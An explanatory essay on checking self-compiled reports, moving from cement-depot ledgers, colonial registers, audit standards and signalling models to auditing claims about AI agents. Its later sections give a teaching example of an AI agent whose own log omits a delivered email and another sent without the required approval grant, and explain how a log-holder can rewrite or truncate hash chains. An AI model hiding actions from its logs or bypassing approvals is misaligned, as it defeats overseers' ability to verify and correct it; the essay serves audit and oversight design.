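# Overseeing an agent that keeps its own records

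## The problem of relying on an agent's own records

Anyone who oversees other people's work judges much of it by records those people compiled. A ministry plans from the crop totals its district offices send in, and an investor buys shares based on a company's accounts. More recently, engineers have begun to rely on summaries that AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence) write about their own work. Whoever compiles the records usually knows more about them than the reader does, and may benefit from errors in them.

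A well-known complaint about relying on an agent's own records comes from British India. In *Some Economic Factors in Modern Life*, Josiah Stamp (1929) tells of an English judge who warned a young man against quoting Indian statistics with too much assurance. The judge said the government loved to collect numbers and turn them into wonderful diagrams, but every figure originally came from the village watchman, "who just puts down what he damn pleases". The remark is now known as "Stamp's law", though Stamp never presented it as his own. He got the story from the young man, Harold Cox, whom the quotation website WIST (2021) identifies as an English economist and politician, and repeated it in a lecture to students in London. Because the anecdote is secondhand, it is rather weak evidence.

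The judge's story had some basis, though. *Section 6 in The Bengal Births And Deaths Registration Act, 1873*, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, required every village watchman to report each birth and death on his beat. According to the online reference work Encyclopedia.pub, comparisons of such registers with the census suggested that 60 percent or more of births and deaths went unrecorded. In the Bombay Presidency, the 1911 census showed that the population had grown by 1.1 million, while the registers implied that it had fallen by 217,469, and migration could not explain the difference. If the censuses were right, the births missing from the registers outnumbered the missing deaths by about 1.3 million. The judge complained that watchmen wrote down whatever they liked, but the problem with the Bombay registers was that births and deaths were left out.

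### Who reports to whom, and what each can see

In economics, *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons, the principal, engage another person, the agent, to perform a service that involves delegated decisions. The terms are also useful outside contracts. A principal, or overseer, can be any party that relies on a report and must act on it. An agent can be any party under oversight, such as a person, an office, a company or a machine. A checker is anyone who tests the agent's report for the principal, such as an auditor or an inspector.

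Suppose a company keeps cement in a depot far from its head office. The depot manager writes a line in a ledger whenever a lorry delivers or collects sacks. Each line is a record, an entry made when something happens. At the end of the month, the manager adds up the lines and tells head office that the depot holds 1,100 sacks. That message is a report, a statement to the principal that summarises records. The number 1,100 is a self-compiled figure, because the manager calculated it from records he controls.

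The manager can walk into the shed and look. Head office cannot, and economists call this kind of gap information asymmetry: one side knows something relevant that the other does not. Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divides the resulting problems into two types. In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot observe what the agent does and cannot work it out from the result, because luck also affects the result. If forty sacks go missing, head office does not know whether the manager left the gate open or a competent thief cut through the fence. In a hidden-information problem, the agent has seen something that the principal has not. Head office may watch the manager order 200 new sacks and still have no idea whether the order was sensible, since only the manager knows how much of the old stock the damp has reached. (Much of the literature calls the two types "moral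 hazard" and "adverse selection". Arrow points out that these terms come from insurance and really fit only special cases.)

A manager's report on his own stock is meant to close the gap, but he compiles it out of sight, using knowledge that head office lacks, so it has both problems too. Arrow notes a version of this in planned economies, where a factory may have reason to hide its full capacity from the central planners to get an easier target. Economists have modelled in some detail how much a listener should believe a speaker who has a stake in the answer.

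### Four ways a self-compiled figure can mislead

Suppose the depot began the month with 1,000 sacks. Lorries brought in 400 and took out 300 for customers, and the manager sold another 50 privately and kept the money. The shed now holds 1,050 sacks, but the manager wants head office to keep believing it holds 1,100.

His simplest method is to leave the private sale out of the ledger, so that the remaining entries add up to 1,100. He can instead make a false entry if a clerk has already recorded that the 50 sacks left. An invented delivery of 50 sacks brings the total back to 1,100. Both methods produce the same report but leave different ledgers behind it, and that difference matters a great deal to whoever has to check the report.

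The manager can also mislead head office with a ledger in which every line is true. A selective summary includes only the facts that suit the agent. He might report the stock on the one day of the month when the shed was fullest, or describe the main shed and leave out the one with the leaking roof. A convenient definition changes what a number counts. If 50 of the 1,000 sacks he reported at the end of last month had already got wet and set hard, the figure was correct as a count of sacks on the premises but too high as a count of sacks anyone could sell, and head office probably never said which it meant.

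Stamp spent years in the British tax administration, and his chapter gives real cases of several of these faults. When the Scottish census asked couples how long they had been married, their answers put 16,755 marriages at less than a year old, but the marriage registers showed that there should have been 31,307. Couples whose first child had arrived too soon after the wedding had reported an earlier wedding date. The Scottish registrar made a special inquiry and found that couples had given the wrong duration for 38 percent of the marriages under a year old. These false entries ruined the first-year figures in a study of fertility. The supertax returns of 1913 had missing entries instead. Stamp compared the returns with the curve that incomes in other countries tended to follow and told his colleagues that they had missed more than a thousand taxpayers in the lowest band. His colleagues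 were annoyed, but they then found the missing taxpayers.

His third case is harder to classify. Crop reporters had to predict whether their district's harvest would be normal, above average or below average, and over the years they predicted above-average crops far more often than the later harvests justified. According to Stamp, they may have reported too early, before drought and pests had done their damage, or they may have picked up an artificial idea of what "normal" was. He does not suggest that they meant to deceive anyone.

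Intent separates distortion from honest error. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, classes a misstatement as fraud if the action behind it was intentional and as error if it was not. Any of the four distortions can also happen by mistake. A tired clerk may forget a line or enter the same delivery twice, and a new manager may summarise the wrong week or misunderstand what head office means by stock. Errors that consistently lean in one direction don't prove bad faith either, as the crop reporters show.

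The distinction between error and fraud matters because someone committing fraud can also falsify the records that would expose it. When a clerk writes 540 for 450, the delivery note still has the right number, and anyone who compares the two will catch the slip. But a manager who invents a delivery can write a delivery note to match. IAASB tells auditors that procedures which work against error may not work against fraud, and that fraud by management is harder to detect than fraud by ordinary employees because managers can often manipulate the records or override the controls. It also leaves the legal question of whether fraud took place to others. A principal can do the same, since it is often possible to establish that a figure is wrong long before anyone can establish why.

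### Occurrence and completeness

Records are right only if everything in them happened and nothing that happened is missing. Auditors call the first property occurrence and the second completeness. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, lists both properties among the claims that a company's managers make, openly or by implication, whenever they present accounts. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions took place in the period, and completeness means that the statements include all the transactions and accounts that belong in them.

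A set of records can have either property without the other. The depot ledger with the invented delivery fails the occurrence test. The ledger that omits the private sale passes that test, since every line in it is true, but fails the completeness test.

Occurrence is easier to test because the checker can start from the entries in the ledger. If she picks the line for the invented delivery, she can ask the supplier whether it sent 50 sacks that day. She may not pick that line, but the more lines she examines, the better her chances. The private sale has no line, so she could confirm every entry with the customer or supplier and still not discover that 50 sacks had gone. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, likewise states that confirming a company's recorded debts will not reveal unrecorded ones.

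To find an omission, the checker has to start from something other than the record being checked. The PCAOB tells auditors to select from a source that would include the omitted items. An auditor who suspects that a company has left out sales can start with the shipping documents and see whether each shipment appears in the books. One who suspects unrecorded purchases can look at the payments the company made afterwards. At the depot, the equivalent source might be a log that the haulage firm keeps of every lorry it sends there. The Bombay shortfall also came to light this way, because the census counted people whether or not a watchman had reported their births.

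Such a source may not exist, or the agent may control that one too. A physical count would catch the cement manager by revealing the difference between 1,050 sacks and 1,100, though head office could not tell from the count alone how the difference arose. Many things that principals care about leave nothing to count afterwards. Cash is the classic difficulty. PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, an interpretation from 1986 that the board has since withdrawn, gives the examples of casinos and some charities, where a banknote that nobody records when it comes in may leave nothing to find later. In such cases the auditor may have to depend on the organisation's own controls over how money is first recorded. Under the same interpretation, a written assurance from managers that the records are complete is not sufficient evidence that they are.

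In a review of audit work, the accountancy body ACCA describes auditors who treated an item as low risk because its recorded value was small, without considering what might be missing from it. This was a mistake, because an account will also look small if someone has removed most of its entries.

### Why principals rely on such figures anyway

Despite these problems, principals accept figures that agents compile themselves because the alternative is usually worse. The agent is present when the events happen, and much of what it knows is hard to pass on. Patients go to a physician because the physician knows more than they do, as Arrow observes, and for the same reason they cannot check whether the physician was as diligent as possible. A principal who refused to hear from the agent because it has the most at stake would lose the best-informed witness.

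Measuring everything a second time is also expensive. Head office could post its own clerk at the depot gate to write a duplicate ledger, but it would then be paying two people to do one job, and it couldn't be sure the second clerk was reliable either. PCAOB treats sampling as well established because examining all the data is seldom worth the cost. The Indian authorities faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. The *Report on the operation carried on in thana Galsi* describes a special operation that the government had to order in 1906 to learn how accurately rural births and deaths were being registered. The operation covered only part of one police area in Burdwan district.

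Some principals could not do the checking even if they had the money. They may lack staff who speak the language, a problem occupying powers have often had, or who know enough about the subject to tell a good answer from a bad one. The IAASB requires the partner in charge of an audit to ensure that the team has enough time and the right specialised skills to deal with fraud, which may mean bringing in forensic accountants or other experts. A small regulator supervising a large company may lack both the time and the experts.

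Auditors routinely work from a company's own figures, but they may not accept them unchecked. The PCAOB's evidence standard requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. The standard also ranks evidence by source, and generally puts a knowledgeable source independent of the company above the company's internal sources. So auditors usually have to decide how much effort to put into checking a figure, rather than whether to believe it or discard it.

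Jensen and Meckling divide the costs of an agency relationship into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends to observe and restrain the agent. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, or compensation for bad behaviour. The residual loss is the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. Say head office spends £3,000 a year on surprise counts, the manager pays £500 for a bond that covers missing stock, and £2,000 worth of cement still disappears without the bond making it good. The agency costs are £5,500. If one more count would cost £1,000 and save £600 of cement, the company is better off losing the cement. A sensible principal should therefore expect some undetected misreporting, because aiming for zero would waste money. Agents also sometimes have reason to arrange checks on themselves.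 An honest manager whom nobody believes may gain from paying for an auditor, and Jensen and Meckling say their theory explains why some managers do so.

To make good use of limited checking, a principal should first work out how useful the report would be if nobody checked it, then state the claim precisely enough to test and trace who writes each record behind it. The next steps are to search the figures for signs of fabrication, look for evidence not written by the agent, and decide what to re-measure, how often to audit, what to penalise and whom to trust with the checking. Finally, the principal needs a plan for reports that nobody manages to verify.

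## How much an unchecked report is worth

The principal learns something from a report only if the agent would probably have reported something else had the facts been different. Suppose a company has 1,000 depots and knows from experience that about 10 percent of them have a serious stock problem. Each month every manager reports either "problem" or "no problem". In the 900 sound depots, 98 percent of managers report no problem, and the rest raise a false alarm. In the 100 bad depots, 80 percent of managers also report no problem. Head office receives 882 reassuring reports from sound depots and 80 from bad ones. Of the 962 depots with a reassuring report, about 8.3 percent have a problem, compared with 10 percent of all depots.

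This is an application of Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. The rule multiplies the prior odds of a problem by the ratio of the chance of getting this report if there is a problem to the chance of getting it if there is none. Here the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 80 to 98, so the odds fall by less than a fifth. If only 10 percent of the managers of bad depots reported no problem, the same report would cut the chance of a problem to about 1.1 percent. Reports of a problem are much more informative. Head office receives 38 of them, 20 from bad depots, so a report of a problem raises the chance that there is one from 10 percent to 53 percent.

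Whether a remaining risk of 8.3 percent is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A more immediate problem is that head office usually doesn't know the 80 percent figure. To measure it, someone would have to find the bad depots and then look up what their managers had reported. Without such a study, head office has to estimate the figure from what the managers want and what they can get away with. Economists have built several models of this.

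### Reports that cost nothing to make

The least promising case is what economists call cheap talk, in which the agent knows the truth, no message is harder to send than another, and the principal cannot check any of them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much the principal can still learn. Duke University's teaching slides on the model (2025) give the example of a regional manager who wants the chief executive to invest more in the region than its prospects justify.

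Suppose a depot manager knows how many sacks of cement local builders will want next month. To head office, every number from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. Head office wants to deliver exactly what the builders need, but the manager wants 50 sacks more because a full shed makes his job easier. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the delivery and its own ideal. On a scale from 0 to 1, with true demand θ, delivery a and bias b = 0.05, head office's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the manager's is −(a − θ − b)².

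If head office believed every figure, the manager would add 50 sacks. If it learned to subtract 50, he would add 100, so no fixed correction would work. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium (where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour) the manager in effect reveals only which of several ranges contains the true figure. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixes incorrect statements in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

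A manager whose demand lies exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting one or the other. Otherwise, managers with demand just to one side of it would also change their messages, and the border would move. Wolitzky (2024) derives the resulting rule for the borders in his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*: aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b. Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, which is 200 sacks here. Three ranges of w, w + 200 and w + 400 sacks must add up to 1,000, so w is about 133. A fourth range would not fit, because the extra widths alone would total 1,200 sacks. The manager therefore has at most three distinguishable messages, with cut points at 0.133 and 0.467.

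| Message | True demand (sacks) | Head office delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 133 | 67 |
| Middle | 133 to 467 | 300 |
| High | 467 to 1,000 | 733 |

A manager whose demand is 133 sacks wants 183, which is halfway between the first two deliveries, so he has no reason to prefer either of the messages that lead to them. Head office can place demand within a range of 133 sacks when it receives the lowest message, but the highest message covers more than half the scale. A principal should therefore give the least weight to reports that favor what the agent wants.

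Acting on these three messages reduces head office's average squared error by about 81 percent compared with having no report. If the bias is 250 sacks or more, even two believable messages are impossible. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which head office ignores every report and the manager has no reason to make them informative. Wolitzky points out that, with these payoffs, both the manager and head office prefer the equilibrium that conveys more.

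Crawford and Sobel's result assumes that the principal knows the size and direction of the agent's bias, and knows that the agent knows the truth. Real principals can often guess the direction but not the size. Reports may also be more informative than the example suggests if the truth comes in large steps. If builders only ordered cement in loads of 250 sacks, a manager who wanted 50 extra sacks would rather report honestly than claim a whole extra load. Asking him to round his answer to the nearest 250 would not have the same effect, because the actual demand would still vary smoothly.

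Some agents want the same decision whatever the truth is, so asking them a simple question about quality is no use. Asking for a comparison may work better. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either of them. The buyer learns nothing from hearing that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Head office could similarly ask a manager which of his two sheds needs a new roof first. The manager must be indifferent between them, though, and Wolitzky doubts that the result holds if the seller has even slight preferences of his own.

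### What silence means

An agent who can withhold records but not falsify them is in a much weaker position. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why using the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say anything true about it or stay silent. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the exact number.

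Economists call this argument unravelling. The seller with the fullest box has a reason to speak. Once he does, the average among the silent sellers falls, so the seller with the next fullest box has a reason to speak too, and so on to the bottom. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

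If this always worked, a principal would hardly need to demand records, because it could assume the worst about anything it had not seen. But Grossman's buyers can verify every statement free of charge, and they know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom says his buyer must be able to check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". He suggests a model in which the buyer cannot do this, but does not pursue it.

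Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. An important reason is that investors often cannot tell whether the manager has anything to disclose. Suppose a depot's condition is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a survey of it exists half the time. A manager with a survey can show it or pretend there is none. If head office rated every depot at 0.5 when no survey was shown, managers would hide all surveys below 0.5. The depots with no survey shown would then average less than 0.5, and once head office lowered its rating to match, managers with surveys just under 0.5 would prefer to show them.

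The process stops at a value t where showing a survey and hiding it earn the same rating. The silent group consists of managers without a survey, whose depots average 0.5, and those with a survey below t, whose depots average t/2. The group's average is (0.25 + 0.25t²)/(0.5 + 0.5t). Setting this equal to t gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

So managers conceal every survey below 0.41, and head office gives that rating to every depot without a reported survey. The rating is right on average, but a ruined depot gets the same 0.41 as one that nobody has surveyed. Concealment also shrinks rather slowly as surveys become more common. If 90 percent of depots have one, managers still hide results below 0.24, and at 99 percent they hide those below 0.09. Similarly, in Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose test shows low quality keeps quiet and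 passes for one whose test was inconclusive.

Bad news can also be left out because the reader's attention is limited. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only k facts, the salesman reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those reported. Head office can properly judge a list of five achievements only if it knows roughly how many the manager had to choose from.

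When nobody can verify a product's quality but everyone can later see whether it breaks down, a guarantee can replace disclosure. Buyers in Grossman's model conclude that a seller who offers less than a full guarantee is trying to mislead them. Head office could similarly test a manager's stock figure by asking him to pay for any shortage at the next count. A refusal would prove less than it does in the model, where breakdowns depend only on quality, because an honest manager may refuse for fear of having to pay for a burglary.

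### Exaggeration and discounting

Most false reports have some drawback for the agent. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) lists penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying the books, and a dislike of lying. He adds a lying cost to Crawford and Sobel's model and assumes that it rises faster as the lie gets bigger. In equilibrium almost every agent overstates, and the principal, who expects this, marks the figures down. The overstatement deceives nobody on average, but an agent who stopped would do worse. If one manager reported the truth, head office would mark his figures down too and send him too few sacks.

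The cement example shows how much more head office can learn when lying hurts the manager. Suppose overstating demand by some number of sacks hurts him as much as a delivery that misses his ideal by the same number. Except when demand is very low, he then overstates by nearly 50 sacks. At that point, the harm from a slightly bigger lie equals the gain from seeming to need slightly more. Head office can subtract the overstatement and recover the true demand, which is far better than relying on one of three vague messages. This fails near the top of the scale, where managers with a demand above roughly 930 sacks all claim the maximum of 1,000 and head office cannot tell them apart.

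If lying cost a quarter as much, the overstatement would approach 200 sacks and managers would start reporting the maximum at lower true figures. As the cost falls towards zero, nearly everyone reports the maximum and the model turns back into cheap talk. A principal should therefore be wary when many agents report the maximum, even if it has learned to correct lower figures.

Head office can make this correction only if it knows how biased the managers are and how much they mind lying, and if it can treat them alike. Real managers vary, so a standard deduction of 50 sacks punishes a scrupulous manager and is too small for a shameless one. Kartik notes that subjects in experiments often convey more of the truth than cheap-talk theory predicts. That is probably a reason to give an unchecked report somewhat more credit than the theory allows, although laboratory subjects' jobs are not at stake.

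### Choosing what to measure

In all these models the agent already knows the truth, but often someone has to investigate first, and the agent chooses how. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) show how much an agent can gain from that choice without lying.

In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The law makes the prosecutor report the full outcome of his investigation, but he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. With no investigation the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are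 guilty and 30 who are innocent. Since the odds are even for each of them, the judge convicts all 60.

She gets 70 verdicts in 100 right, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The prosecutor's truthful report was therefore worth nothing to her, even though she knew exactly how he had designed the investigation. A principal who sees only the result, and not how the test was designed, is in a worse position. Such a principal should ask how often the same test would have given the same result in a bad case. That rate, three sevenths here, plays the same role as the 80 percent in the depot example. A depot manager who picks the day and the shed for a stock count has much the same power as the prosecutor.

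Alonso and Câmara (2023), in *Organizing Data Analytics*, study an agent who designs a test and may also falsify its result. A business manager wants headquarters to adopt his new product. He can choose to test it only on city customers, who are more likely to approve of it, and he can report a pass when the product has failed. Headquarters sees the test's design, and an audit then uncovers the true result with a probability that headquarters set in advance.

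If audits cost nothing, headquarters should use one that never fails when the test is fixed, but not necessarily when the manager designs the test. An audit that never fails puts the manager in the prosecutor's position. Headquarters can trust the result he reports, so he picks the most lenient test that will still persuade it. If the audit sometimes fails, headquarters has reason to doubt a reported pass, and the manager has to offer a stricter test.

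Suppose, as in the prosecutor example, that 30 percent of new products are good and that headquarters adopts a product if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. If the audit is certain to succeed, headquarters makes the right decision 70 percent of the time. In the arrangement that Alonso and Câmara find best, the audit succeeds two times in three, and falsifying has no downside for the manager in three sevenths of cases and isn't worth it in the rest. He then chooses a test that is never wrong, and headquarters decides correctly 90 percent of the time, even though some reports are falsified.

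Tolerating falsification on the strength of this result would be rash, because headquarters has to commit itself to auditing less well than it could. If the manager expects headquarters to change its mind once he has chosen the test, he will go back to the lenient one. It is safer to conclude that the principal should take the design of the test away from the agent where it can. With an unbiased designer, the conflict disappears and a certain audit is best again. Alonso and Câmara point out that outsiders often know too little about the business to design a good test. They also find that a designer with the manager's bias is better than the manager himself, provided the manager still runs the test. Such a designer does not bear the cost of falsifying a bad result, so he has less reason to avoid one by making the test lenient.

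### Questions to ask before any check

Before checking anything, a principal can ask what the agent gains from each possible answer, starting with pay. Roger (2012), in *Optimal contract under moral hazard with soft information*, models an agent who alone sees the outcome of his work and whose pay depends on the outcome he reports. The more steeply pay rises with results, the more reason he has to work hard, but also to misreport, and the temptation is strongest when results are worst. A manager on a fixed wage has little reason to invent sales, but he may also make few. Reports can also be biased downward. A factory manager in a planned economy gains by making the factory look less capable than it is, so low figures are the ones to doubt there.

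The principal should also ask what the agent would have to do to make a false answer convincing. Typing a different number into a monthly email takes no effort, but inventing a delivery may require a forged note, a cooperative driver and a supplier who will not contradict the story. If a lie would take no effort and nobody would ever discover it, a favourable report deserves little weight.

Whether a principal can interpret silence depends on whether he knows that a record exists. A blank page in a village register might mean that there were no births that week or that the watchman did not write them down. A principal can often remove this doubt in advance by making the record compulsory. If every depot manager must count his stock on the first Monday of the month and report the result even when nothing has changed, a missing count means that he either did not do it or does not want to show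 it.

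## Stating the claim and tracing who writes each record

Suppose the depot manager tells head office that his cement stocks are adequate. An inspector who then counts 1,050 sacks cannot tell whether he was right, because he never said which stocks he meant, on what day, or how many sacks would be enough. He can decide all three after hearing her count. An AI developer who says "our agent is safe" can likewise decide what counts as unsafe after seeing what the agent did.

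Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the claim refers to, and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to get from named writers
- a decision rule, fixed before anyone gives a verdict

Zhao adapted this from a rule for accountants. Before accepting certain assurance work, they must ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence.

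The manager's claim might become: "At close of business on 31 March, the depot's two sheds held 1,100 saleable sacks under version 2 of the stock rules." Version 2 excludes sacks that have got wet. The records are the manager's ledger and a count by head office staff before the gate opens the next morning, and the claim fails if the count differs from 1,100 by more than 10. The claim names the version because the manager could otherwise use whichever one gave the better figure. The 10-sack limit is the decision rule, and without it the two sides would argue about how large a shortage mattered after seeing the shortage.

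A claim that includes a number can still be vague. Zhao gives the example of a tool that looks for AI agents with more permissions than their tasks need. It scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, where misses and false alarms both lower the score. A rule that flagged every AI agent would have scored 0.601, and the tool's score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the test data came from. Nobody can check the claim "Our evaluation shows that the tool works" without at least a baseline and a named data source.

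The precise version of a claim often covers less than the original. In Zhao's main example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the firm's AI agent sent outside the firm in March, and it allows a person to approve several documents at once. Evidence for the narrow claim does not support the broad one, so a principal should compare the two wordings before paying for a check, especially if the agent drafted the narrower wording.

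### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one action broke the policy. It is supported only if evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

In the email example, which Zhao invented for teaching, the firm's policy requires a grant for each email that leaves the firm with an attachment. A grant is a permission issued by an authorization server. It must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

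Each of the three logs has a different writer. The AI agent logs its own actions, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, logs deliveries.

| What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|
| The AI agent's settings but no logs | The March claim is undecidable |
| Email 19: all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied |
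| Email 23: the AI agent's log has a user's confirmation in its chat window, the gateway delivered the email, and the complete grant log has no grant for it | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| Email 31: the AI agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| A fourth email: the gateway has four emails from the AI agent's account, but the AI agent's log has three | Undecidable for this email |

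The settings show what the AI agent could do, but not what it sent. Email 19 has a match, but the claim about March would still need one for each of the other deliveries.

Neither email 23 nor email 31 has a grant on record. The server's log was complete for the period in which someone could have approved email 23, so the missing grant means that nobody did. The user's confirmation doesn't make email 23 compliant, because the AI agent's own interface recorded it and the policy requires a grant from the server. Finding that email 23 broke the policy doesn't establish what the user understood or intended. Someone may have approved email 31 during the lost hour, so Zhao would report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping and not accuse anyone of breaking the policy.

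The AI agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email would show which of these happened.

An honest firm that loses records in a storage accident can fairly be judged "undecidable", but a dishonest firm might hope for the same verdict after deleting the grant log. If the principal treats that verdict as a pass, agents have a reason to delete records that would count against them.

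### Why support needs a record from someone else

Zhao proves that an auditor can properly return "supported" only if the evidence meets three conditions. The proofs assume that the AI agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their records but never invent any. The proofs also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, keep accurate logs that the agent and its team cannot tamper with.

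All three proofs use the same idea. Suppose the claim is true in one possible version of March and false in another, but both versions would leave the auditor with identical records. A verdict of "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them, so the only sound answer is "undecidable".

The first condition is coverage, which means evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. Suppose the auditor has only the AI agent's log, which lists 40 emails with valid grants. The log would be the same whether the agent sent only those 40 or also sent a forty-first without a grant and left it out. In the second case, the gateway's log would contain 41 deliveries.

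The evidence must also show that someone approved the particular action, including the details that determine its effect. If only the AI agent records approvals, or if the server's log omits the recipient, the records could look the same even if nobody had approved that email. A person doesn't have to click "yes" for every message. Zhao argues that doing so may encourage people to approve without thinking, and that a batch approval is just as easy to check if it lists the documents and the recipient.

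Finally, the auditor needs evidence that the log is complete, as well as evidence of its integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries. The log of 40 emails could pass every test of integrity even if it omitted a forty-first email.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A gateway gives full coverage only if every email must pass through it, and a gateway run by the firm's own IT department is only as independent as that department. Zhao has not tested the method on real records. Still, the proofs show why a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. One email and a complete grant log are enough to establish that the firm broke its policy, but supporting a claim requires records that would have exposed any violation.

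### Lists that the company made

Financial auditors face the coverage problem whenever they work from a list compiled by the company. An auditor who wants to know whether managers authorised all payments might ask for a list of the payments, pick 60 and find a signature on each. If someone removed the unauthorised payments before printing the list, checking 600 would not reveal them either. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard on audit evidence, uses the same example of payments to explain why a test is less reliable when the list is incomplete.

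The standard calls such a list "information produced by the entity". Before relying on it, the auditor must evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the purpose, which includes getting evidence, where necessary, that it is accurate and complete. The auditor must also judge whether it is precise and detailed enough. A sales figure rounded to the nearest million pounds will not reveal a theft of £50,000, however carefully someone prepared it. The American rule described earlier is slightly stricter because the PCAOB does not limit tests of accuracy and completeness to cases where they seem necessary.

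The PCAOB has also added a rule about documents that come from outsiders but reach the auditor through the company, such as electronic shipping documents and purchase orders. The auditor has to learn where the company got them and how it received, stored and processed them, then test either whether the company changed them or the controls that should prevent changes. At the depot, a supplier's delivery note starts as outside evidence, but the manager could change it before forwarding a copy.

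The new rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so it now covers most audits of calendar-year 2026 accounts. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) explains an exception that lets an auditor skip the separate test after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that the company changed the information in a way that makes it unreliable.

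The international standard, ISA 500, is under revision, but the current version remains in force. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board approved a draft in June 2026 and will take comments until 15 December. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB, summarises the draft in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Under the draft, auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of all information they use as evidence, whereas now they only have to consider them. They would also have to support the evaluation by testing controls or in some other way. The new version would take effect about 18 months after the final text is approved.

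Under both the American and the international rules, an auditor who finds that two sources disagree must do whatever is needed to resolve the conflict and consider what it means for the rest of the audit. If the firm in Zhao's example found that its AI agent had left one email out of the log, the firm would have good reason to doubt that the log was complete for other months too.

### What a tamper-evident log can and cannot reveal

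Sellers of software for AI agents often present "tamper-evident" logs as proof that a record is trustworthy. Most such logs use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the hash of the entry before it.

A simple example with the depot ledger shows how a chain works. Each line's code is the last two digits of the previous code times 7 plus the number of sacks, with zero as the starting code. Lines for 40, 25 and 60 sacks then get the codes 40, 05 and 95. If the manager later changes the 25 to 75, the second code should be 55 and the third 45, so anyone who recalculates the codes will see that the second line no longer matches its recorded code.

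Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same hash. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, each row stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. To check the log, a program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break. The program can distinguish a missing sequence number from a row whose contents have changed.

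The manager can respond by changing the 25 to 75 and then correcting all the later codes. The toy chain now ends in 45 and is consistent. He could also tear out the third line, leaving a shorter chain that ends in 05 and is just as valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, acknowledges both weaknesses in the system's own log. Someone who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain or cut it short.

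A digital signature protects the ledger from the manager only if someone else holds the secret key. The signer uses that key to compute a value from the entries, and anyone can check the value with a matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot change an entry and sign it again, but a manager who holds the key can rewrite the ledger and sign the new version.

A checkpoint stops the manager. It is a note of the latest code and the number of entries, held by someone he does not control. If head office has written down "three lines, ending in 95", it will notice both the rewritten chain and the shortened one. A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it, so a manager who sends one each evening can still rewrite that day's lines in the afternoon.

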